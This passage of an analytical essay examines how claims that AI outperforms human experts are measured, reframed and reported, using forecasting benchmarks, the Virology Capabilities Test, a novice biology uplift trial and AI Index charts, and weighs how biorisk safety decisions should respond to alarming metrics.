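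The medalists therefore didn't invent their standard in September, but their field had seldom enforced it when people were winning. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a further objection in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians accepted computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. In his view, if a community can slowly digest such a proof, it can do the same with one from an AI.

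Nguyen's examples show that an opaque proof can become useful later, but they don't show that AI proofs will yield as many ideas as human ones. Someone could test this by listing recent AI and human proofs of comparable importance now, then counting in a few years how many later papers use each proof's methods on a different problem. The count would be imperfect because mathematicians may be more willing to study a colleague's proof than an AI's. But without a measure like this, no result could refute the claim that AI solves problems without adding understanding.

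### Moving the goalposts

Moving the goalposts means raising the standard for a claim after someone has met it. People who accuse AI's critics of this have a good case. A critic says that only real intelligence could pass a certain test, an AI passes it, and the critic then says that the test never measured intelligence. If this happens often enough, "AI still trails experts" means only that critics can still name a test AI hasn't passed.

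The critics also have a good case, because some tests did fail. Sceptics were right to call SQuAD too narrow, since the systems that passed its human score in 2018 couldn't do much of what a good reader can. Tests can also become less useful over time. Good Judgment points out that the sources and types of ForecastBench's dataset questions are now public, so developers can train for questions that surprised the superforecasters in 2024.

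Even sound changes of metric bias the overall record if people make them after only one kind of result. Suppose AI and experts are equally good, and critics switch to an equally sound metric whenever the AI wins but keep the original whenever it loses. The AI then has to win twice, so its chance of a recognised victory falls from 50% to 25% if the two metrics are independent, and to 33% if they correlate at 0.5. If enthusiasts instead demand a new metric only after the AI loses, its chance rises to 75% and 67% in the same two cases.

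The best protection is to keep the old claim separate from the new one. A critic can say that AI has beaten people on SQuAD, that this matters less than expected, and that a harder test should come next, but it is a mistake to use the harder test to deny the first result. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, he kept the same standard and conceded that AI forecasters were now close.

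### The reversal test

One way to judge a change of metric is to ask whether the same people would have made it if the other side had won. ForecastBench's index easily passes this test, because squared probabilities are equally hard to read whether AI or humans are ahead.

Good Judgment is a harder case, but an informative one, because the firm wrote about the same benchmark before and after its superforecasters lost the lead. In April 2026, when they were ahead on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, it called their edge "striking" and described those questions as the closest to its clients' needs. In July, after Cassi had passed them, it complained that many market questions were the wrong kind. The firm had changed which criteria it put first, but the criteria themselves were much the same. Its April post had already said that some market questions were dataset questions "in market clothing",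 and had objected to the old human forecasts and the lack of teamwork.

Good Judgment did not treat luck even-handedly. In April it dismissed a brief lead by several Google DeepMind models as "noise in a small sample". It gave no such warning about the superforecasters' own lead on market questions, which was based on 56 resolved questions and ended on 29 June.

We can rarely compare what people said before and after seeing the results, so the test usually relies on what they say they would have done. They can be sincere and still be wrong. The researchers Gelman and Loken discuss believed they would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like. Anything a person wrote before the result is better evidence than what they say afterwards.

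A change can also fail the test and still be correct. A team may check its scoring script only because its AI lost, and find a real bug. The corrected score is better, so the team should keep the fix, but it should also search for errors that favoured the AI.

The reversal test can also make the opposite mistake and pass a metric choice that it should fail, which does more damage to the error rate. An editor who always leads with the most dramatic of ten metrics, whichever side it favours, passes the test because they would do the same if the winner were reversed. Yet if AI and experts are equally good and the metrics are independent, that editor will find at least one significant result at the 5% level about 40% of the time. The test misses this because it detects favouritism, and choosing a metric after the results inflates error even when the editor favours neither side.

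Some reasons for changing a metric apply to only one side. For example, test questions can leak into a model's training data, and radiologists can tire over a long session. If someone discards leaked questions after an AI wins, it doesn't make sense to ask whether they would have done the same had the radiologists won, because the leak would then have mattered much less. It is more useful to check the reason directly. If leaked questions explain the AI's lead, the lead should shrink on questions written after the AI's training ended, and anyone can write down that prediction before running the test.

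## How these claims reach headlines and policy

Most people who hear that AI has beaten experts read it in a headline or policy briefing and never see the data. Someone shortens the claim at each step between the results table and what they read, often leaving out which metric, people and test conditions produced the verdict.

### Spin in abstracts and press releases

Researchers who study medical publishing use "spin" to mean wording that makes a result look better than the primary outcome justifies. In *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes*, Boutron and colleagues (2010) examined 72 trials whose primary outcome was not significant. They found spin in 18% of titles, 38% of abstract results sections, and 58% of abstract conclusions.

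In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz and colleagues (2012) followed 70 trials from abstract to press release to news coverage. They found spin in 40% of the abstracts' conclusions, 47% of the press releases and 51% of the 41 news items they could match to a trial. A press release was 5.6 times as likely to contain spin if the abstract's conclusion did.

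Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 university press releases with the papers behind them and the news stories that followed:

| Exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories, if the press release did | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
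| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Human effects claimed from animal studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the distortion therefore seems to begin with researchers and their universities. But these are correlations, and some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Sumner and colleagues also measured exaggeration relative to the paper, so they didn't count any already in it. The percentages come from medicine and may be higher or lower for AI.

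### How o3 beat 94% of virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety released it with academic partners in April 2025. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes 322 questions, most with an image. The team dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, and other virologists reviewed the answers.

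For the human benchmark, virologists named the methods they knew best, and each answered questions chosen to match. They could use the internet, according to the announcement *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*. They averaged 22.1% on these questions, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test.

Those two averages cover different mixes of questions, so SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on that person's own set, and o3 outscored 94% of them. This is the fairer comparison, and tailoring the questions to each virologist should have helped the humans. But a percentile doesn't show the size of a lead, or that o3 got more than half of the questions wrong.

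The percentile also depends on how many questions each person answers. Suppose every virologist has a 22.1% chance of getting a question right and o3 has a 43.8% chance. With five questions per person, o3 would beat about 76% of the virologists, counting ties as half. With 20 questions it would beat about 93%, and with 100 it would beat nearly all of them. The gap in skill is the same in all three cases, but a virologist is less likely to outscore o3 by luck on a longer test.

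The scoring rule also affects the size of the lead. Each question behind these scores offers several statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false one. If a question has five statements, someone who judges each correctly 74% of the time gets 0.74⁵, or 22%, of the questions right, while someone who judges each correctly 85% of the time gets 44%. A score twice as high can therefore reflect a gap of only 11 points in accuracy on individual statements. o3 would still win, but "twice as good as experts" would be a misleading summary.

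The choice of human benchmark could matter more than either of these. The answer key reflects a consensus of several virologists, but each test taker worked alone. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls routinely asking several colleagues for advice when an experiment failed. Virologists who could do that during the test might have scored well above 22.1%, just as researchers in TASTE agreed more often after talking to a partner.

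### From a written test to "in the lab"

The wording grew stronger as the result spread. In the newsletter *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety, one of the test's developers, took the results to suggest that AI "has surpassed human experts in practical virology knowledge". That turns a score on one test into a claim about a field. Chow's exclusive for TIME, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, gave the raw scores, but its headline placed the contest in the lab, although neither side did lab work for the test. eWeek credited GPT-4o with beating most virologists, although SecureBio's 94% figure is for o3.

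The claim then appeared in official documents. The OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, classed the news as a credible risk that had not yet caused harm. Its summary of the study is labeled "AI generated" and gives no scores.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cited the result in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries. They wrote that a recent model "outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols". That sentence omits the raw scores and the fact that this was a written test, but in the next sentence they warned of substantial uncertainty about what such abilities mean for real risk. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing on the report, repeats the 94% but follows it with a point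 about ease of access for people without expertise instead of that warning.

A report can include the caveats to its results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November for a new language model, gives an expert score of 21.1% on the VCT questions without images. It states that the results don't apply to the full test, and that VCT measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. It also describes a test of 279 questions, not 322, so its scores may not be directly comparable with o3's.

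The same o3 result can appear in at least five forms:

| Way of stating it | Figure |
|---|---|
| Questions right | 43.8% |
| Questions wrong | 56.2% |
| Lead over the experts' average | 21.7 points |
| Score as a percentage of the experts' | 198% |
| Experts beaten on their own questions | 94% |

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, describes AI systems as "up to 90% better than human experts" at troubleshooting laboratory work. A hurried reader could take that to mean better than 90% of experts. A relative improvement of 90% could describe a model that scored 38% against the experts' 20%, or one that scored 95% against their 50%.

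### Would another metric have changed the decisions?

VCT influenced at least one company's plans before publication. Its developers had sent results to the major AI companies months earlier, according to Chow. xAI (2025) then listed VCT in a February draft of its risk management framework, with 15% as an example threshold and the experts' 22.1% for reference. The company had not settled on either the test or the threshold. When Chow asked other companies about the study, OpenAI pointed to new safeguards on its latest models, and Google declined to comment. Anthropic had included VCT results in its published model reports without proposing specific measures.

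It is harder to show that the 94% figure caused any decision. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists VCT among the three most common public benchmarks in the biological risk tests it reviewed. However, benchmarks of all kinds made up only about 40% of Anthropic's tests and 50% of OpenAI's, compared with about 80% of Google DeepMind's. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as a precaution, without "definitive evidence", and Google DeepMind added them to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because of an early warning alert.

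Choosing a different metric from the table would probably not have changed these decisions, because o3 beats the experts on each comparison. Even the average virologist would have exceeded xAI's example threshold of 15%. A rule that flagged only models answering at least half the questions correctly would not have flagged o3, but half is an arbitrary threshold on a test where experts get 22%.

The companies were worried about whether AI could help a novice make a weapon, which VCT doesn't measure. Evidence from a large laboratory trial with novices might have made a difference, but the companies would have released all these models before seeing the result.

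### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published that trial in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks. A random half could use the internet, and the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The registered primary outcome was finishing three core tasks that together model the making of a virus.

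| Result | With AI | Internet only | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Primary, P = 0.759 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Secondary, P = 0.059 |
| The same, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | Secondary, P = 0.025 |
| Success on a typical task | 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) | – | Post hoc |
| Further along, out of 22 steps | 21 | 1 | Added for detail |

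Neither "AI gives novices no help", based on the top row, nor "AI helps novices in the lab", based on the others, would be a fair summary of the trial. Only nine people finished the core tasks, four of them with AI. The interval for the primary outcome runs from a 76% lower success rate with AI to a rate 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, and they estimate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

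The evidence for a benefit is also weak. The P values are one-sided, and a two-sided test would raise the 0.025 to about 0.05. The 21 steps out of 22 are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI "did improve cell culture performance", which is too strong for a P value of 0.059, although the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Their abstract is more careful, putting the primary outcome first and labeling the pooled estimate as post hoc.

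They also lowered the bar for success on one task after the trial ended, but before learning who had used AI.

The novice trial doesn't contradict VCT, because a model may answer an expert's question well and still be of little use to a novice who doesn't know what to ask. Similarly, GPT-4 outscored doctors in another trial, but access to it didn't significantly help them. Participants in both groups of the novice trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI models in that trial are all now well over a year old, so it is poor evidence about what novices could do with current ones.

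The *International AI Safety Report* appeared in the same month but covered only evidence from before December 2025, so it could not cite any of these outcomes. In it, Bengio and colleagues mentioned an industry-funded trial that had not yet reported results, probably Hong and colleagues' trial. They wrote that controlled studies and benchmarks suggested AI helped substantially more than the internet alone, but that larger studies were needed to confirm this. Hong and colleagues' trial was larger, and its primary outcome did not confirm it.

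OpenAI's earlier study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, reported "mild uplifts" from access to a model. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts gained 0.88 points and students 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Here too, a headline or later document could accurately report either a small benefit or no significant benefit.

### Charts that put people at 100%

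Summary charts often remove the units. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual survey, divides each year's best AI score by a human score, so 100% means matching that score. It states that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, rose from about 60% to "close to 100%" in a year, but the highest raw score shown later in the same chapter is 76.8%. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reported a jump "from 60 to nearly 100 percent", which most readers would take to mean that AI had almost solved the test.

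A scale that sets the human score at 100% has a different maximum for each test. A perfect model would reach 123% on GPQA Diamond, where the human score is 81.2%, and 452% on VCT. A line at 115% may therefore be near the maximum on one test and far from it on another. The gap also looks different if the chart counts wrong answers instead of right ones. The best model in the Index scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, giving 15% more right answers than the experts and 63% fewer wrong ones.

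The 100% line can also stand for different people on different tests. In the chapter's detailed charts, the human score is the best expert's for MMMU, a test with diagrams and tables, but an average for GPQA Diamond. If the Index had used the 70% scored by OpenAI's recruits on GPQA Diamond, the 115% would have become 133%. Every AI score is from the best model that year, which gives AI an advantage when the human score is an average. Bengio and colleagues use the same kind of chart for tests related to biological and chemical weapons, so readers can see that models passed the expert line but not how many questions they still got wrong.

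The Index also contains results that can produce headlines saying AI trails humans. It reports that the top model read clocks correctly about half the time, compared with 90% for people. Claw Times highlighted the finding that the best agents score roughly half as well as specialists with PhDs on complex work. A chart that showed raw scores, named the human group and marked the highest possible score would make both kinds of headline easier to check.

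### Who gains from which verdict

An AI company launching a model wants it to beat professionals at office work, because that attracts customers. But the company may prefer the model to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, because a high score can lead to delays and expensive safeguards. A warning that a model is too dangerous to release freely can also be good publicity, because it implies that the model is powerful. Both a headline such as *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab* and the company's own launch post may therefore help sell the model.

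People who build tests benefit when the results are striking. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, invited proposals for tests hard enough to "rule in" serious risks, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million. Such tests are useful because an easy test can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. But an organisation that depends on these grants has more to gain from finding danger than from finding none. The Center for AI Safety helped develop VCT and also campaigns on AI risk. In Chow's article, the center's director called it reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months.

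Professions can lose status and income if the public believes AI does their work better. Their members may still welcome AI. Virologists who took VCT told SecureBio that a model as good as they are would make them much more productive. In forecasting, Good Judgment sells human judgment and other firms sell AI forecasts, so each side has a commercial reason to prefer a different answer to whether AI beats superforecasters.

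The funders of Hong and colleagues' trial probably had different interests. The Frontier Model Forum represents AI companies, which would gain from a finding that their models don't help novices. Sentinel Bio supports work on biosecurity, which attracts more money when the threat looks serious. Each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but neither had authority over the design. Combined with registration and blinded assessment, this arrangement protects against bias better than having a single funder with no apparent stake.

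### Should safety decisions follow the most alarming metric?

The case for doing so starts from the cost of mistakes. If safeguards cost *c*, and would prevent a loss *L* that has probability *p* without them, they are worth having when

*p* > *c*/*L*.

If the loss would be a thousand times the cost of the safeguards, a probability of loss above 0.1% is enough to justify them. A company that can't show the probability is below that level therefore has reason to adopt them, even if it hasn't shown that its model is dangerous. One alarming result from a sound test may be enough to keep the company from showing that the probability is that low.

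Vaccaro and colleagues apply this reasoning to statistics, arguing that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks and that researchers should report both corrected and uncorrected P values. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* makes a similar argument. It admits that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" but holds that the stakes justify acting early. Anthropic cites the combination of high consequences and increasing plausibility.

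The main objection to acting on the worst result is that false alarms add up across tests, just as lucky wins do. Among many metrics, at least one will nearly always look alarming, so following this rule would mean acting nearly every time, and the tests would no longer help anyone decide. Safeguards can also block researchers who work on vaccines, and Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

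An alarming metric can also seem reasonable at first and still be wrong. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a method that the UK institute developed for judging whether AI can write useful laboratory instructions. On a harmless test about modifying petunias, an automatic grader passed 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview. Human experts, who applied the same rubric more strictly, downgraded more than 70% of a small sample of passing answers from the models tested. A policymaker who saw only the 86% figure would have badly overestimated the model.

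The choice of metric can also exaggerate small numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues measure how much AI helps with harmful tasks as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, and suggest a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that matters for safety. By that standard, Hong and colleagues' trial is reassuring about the models it tested, because the upper end of its interval is 2.6. But if nobody in the internet group had finished and one person with AI had, the ratio would have been infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a reason for the highest scrutiny, even though only one person had finished.

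I think the objection is a good argument against a rule to search for the worst number, but there is still a good case for caution. A company can be as cautious as it likes by naming a few tests in advance and setting low thresholds for them, as xAI's draft began to do. It can then add safeguards when a model crosses any of them, without claiming that the model has surpassed experts or would help a novice. Being unable to rule out those possibilities is reason enough to act, and saying so describes the evidence accurately.

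The right threshold depends on whether the company can reverse its decision. If a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can add filters after one alarming result and relax them if a better test finds little danger. It can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, so a single alarming result is a stronger reason to delay publication. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, four leading companies accept that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities and rely on safeguards to prevent misuse. For those models, testing whether the filters can be bypassed matters more to the decision than another comparison with virologists.
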